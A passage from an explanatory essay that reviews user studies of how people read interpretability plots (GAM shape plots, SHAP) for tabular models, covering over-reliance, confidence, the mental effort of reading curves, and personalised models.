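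The researchers had rearranged the feature names in the importance rankings and the explanations of single predictions shown to about half of the participants, so that the least important features seemed to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they considered it about as ready for use as the others did, and few people in either group mentioned suspicions. Overall, about two thirds of participants leaned towards using the model.

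People who felt they understood the plots tended to answer the reading questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.49. Those with more machine learning experience also read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model.

### Quick answers from ready-made plots

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) followed this up with a controlled experiment on 119 practitioners, using the same census data, again with the false ages of 38. One group had a boosted model and had to produce any plots themselves. The others had GAM plots, SHAP plots, or one of two interactive tools for exploring the data and the model. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which age range was most likely to have a high income and why the model had misclassified a particular person.

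| Group | Minutes spent | Effort (1–7) | Hints used (out of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made plots | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| GAM plots | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| SHAP plots | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Interactive tool with a GAM | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40% on average. The groups with ready-made plots scored only slightly higher, but they weren't necessarily guessing, because some wrong options were designed to attract people who glanced at a plot or relied on common beliefs about income.

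Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. A clear plot gives them such an answer quickly. The group without plots read more documentation and wrote more code, so they had more chances to find out if their first idea was wrong.

The experiment is better evidence against giving people finished plots than against using plots at all. It doesn't show that people are better off without explanations, because the group without ready-made plots could still make their own, and for at least one question the hint contained a plot that the other groups saw automatically. Hints alone can't explain the gap, because users of the interactive tools took at least as many hints and scored no higher.

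Across all the groups, people who were more confident in their answers were slightly less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25. The earlier figure of 0.49 concerned reading values from plots, whereas the 2024 questions also required judgements about the data and the model, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Part of the negative correlation may reflect the group without ready-made plots, which was less confident and more accurate.

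### Experts and novices

People did much better in a study that gave them more time and had researchers observe them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who used SHAP to examine a model of survival on the Titanic, in sessions that averaged 68 minutes. Novices answered 80.9% of ten questions about the model correctly and experts 74.2%, and both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. With so few participants, the difference of 6.7 points has a standard error of about 7, so it doesn't show that novices read the plots better.

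The study had no group without SHAP, and its questions differed from the 2024 questions, so it can't show whether the plots helped. It does suggest that people can answer most questions about a model if they take their time.

Experts mainly used SHAP to check their own hypotheses. Several blamed it for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two told these apart. Novices tended to accept the plots as true. One misremembered the plot for sex as showing that men, not women, were more likely to survive, and thought an individual prediction agreed with this.

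Experts preferred partial dependence plots and other dense displays because they let them draw their own conclusions. Novices preferred simple bar charts and called the denser plots "cluttered" and "noisy".

### Mistakes in a model with visible weights

These studies compare software packages or groups of people, so they can't isolate the effect of transparency. An earlier paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), reports four experiments that did isolate it, using 3,800 members of the public and a simple linear model. In the first, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices in New York City, most of them with the model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. All four versions gave the same predictions for these apartments, so any difference in behaviour had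 to come from how the researchers presented the model.

For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. The experiment measured how well people could predict the model's output, how closely they followed it and whether they corrected its mistakes.

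People predicted the output best when they could see the weights of the two-feature model. But they didn't follow this model significantly more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though its estimates were more accurate than their own. People who could see the weights were also less likely to correct the two bad predictions. A second experiment with prices typical of the whole United States gave similar results.

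Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted people from the apartment itself. In their third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

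These results apply only partly to shape plots. The participants had to notice a bad prediction for one apartment, whereas a doctor reviewing the asthma plot is looking for a bad pattern in the whole model, which the plot shows directly. The experiments are therefore a stronger warning about showing a model's workings to someone making a decision than about reviewing its curves beforehand. But the data scientists who accepted the spike at 38 were doing something closer to a review, and most of them missed the problem too.

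### The effort of reading a curve

If readers are overloaded, simpler curves might help. Kruschel and colleagues asked 57 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, how much mental effort shape plots required. They had recruited 83 people but excluded 26 who got at least one of five questions wrong in a test of reading line graphs. The 144 plots came from three kinds of GAM and had no labels or context that might have affected the ratings.

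The best predictor of effort was the number of kinks, meaning points where the curve changes from rising to falling or the reverse:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

This formula explains 86.4% of the variance in the plots' average ratings, though individual ratings vary more. It predicts efforts of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1 for three plots of the same feature with 4, 6 and 50 kinks. Because of the logarithm, an extra kink raises the predicted effort more for a curve with few kinks than for one with many.

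The ratings measure how hard a plot feels to read, not whether people understand it. But Kruschel and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that more people misread values on plots with higher predicted effort. They suggest that developers could adjust a GAM to reduce the predicted effort while keeping the model's accuracy.

Following that advice could remove what a reader needs to see. Suppose a curve for income rises until age 50 and then falls, with one kink and a predicted effort of 2.7. A false spike at 38 adds a peak and a dip, which raises the predicted effort to 3.6. A developer who smooths the spike away makes the plot easier to read, perhaps with little loss of accuracy, but the bad ages remain in the data and can still distort the curve, as the filled-in PF ratios did with splines.

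Smoothing can also bring a curve closer to the truth, for example by removing false jumps like those tree-based models added in Chang and colleagues' simulation. A developer can't tell from the number of kinks which of these cases applies. The number also doesn't reflect some kinds of complexity. A curve that rises in twenty separate jumps has no kinks, so it gets the same predicted effort as a straight line.

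### Fitting the curves to the reader

Equally accurate GAMs can have quite different curves, so a developer could give each reader the version they find most helpful. Rosenberger and colleagues tested this with their 92 models of bicycle rentals. They cite two meta-analyses that found no improvement in people's performance attributable to explanations. They also cite research in which explanations helped when designers fitted them to the user and the task.

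The 108 participants had management experience and played managers at a bike-sharing company. Each rated how helpful several models were. For 53 of them, an algorithm used the ratings to learn which settings the person liked, such as fewer features or curves that could only rise or only fall, and then chose a final model to match. The other 55 got a randomly chosen final model.

The 53 people ended up with 44 different models, which Rosenberger and colleagues see as evidence that no single model suits everyone. This count is weak evidence by itself, because 53 random picks from the 92 models would be expected to give about 40 different ones. The ratings are more informative, because some people consistently liked a setting that others consistently disliked.

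Personalisation made no significant difference to what people learned. Participants wrote five insights for managing the company, and the researchers gave each insight up to six points for being specific, relevant to the business and analytically complex. The average was 1.82 with a personalised model and 1.88 with a random one. Ratings of ease of use, effort and usefulness didn't differ significantly either. Both groups rated their models as very useful, even though most of the insights only described the plots.

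The experiment measured what people preferred and what they wrote, but not whether they could predict a model's output or notice its errors. A preference could make errors harder to notice. If rentals fall on very hot days, a manager who prefers a temperature curve that can only rise won't see the fall, while a colleague with a different model will. Each plot would show its model exactly, and if the models were equally accurate, neither manager could learn from the accuracy scores that one plot was missing the fall.
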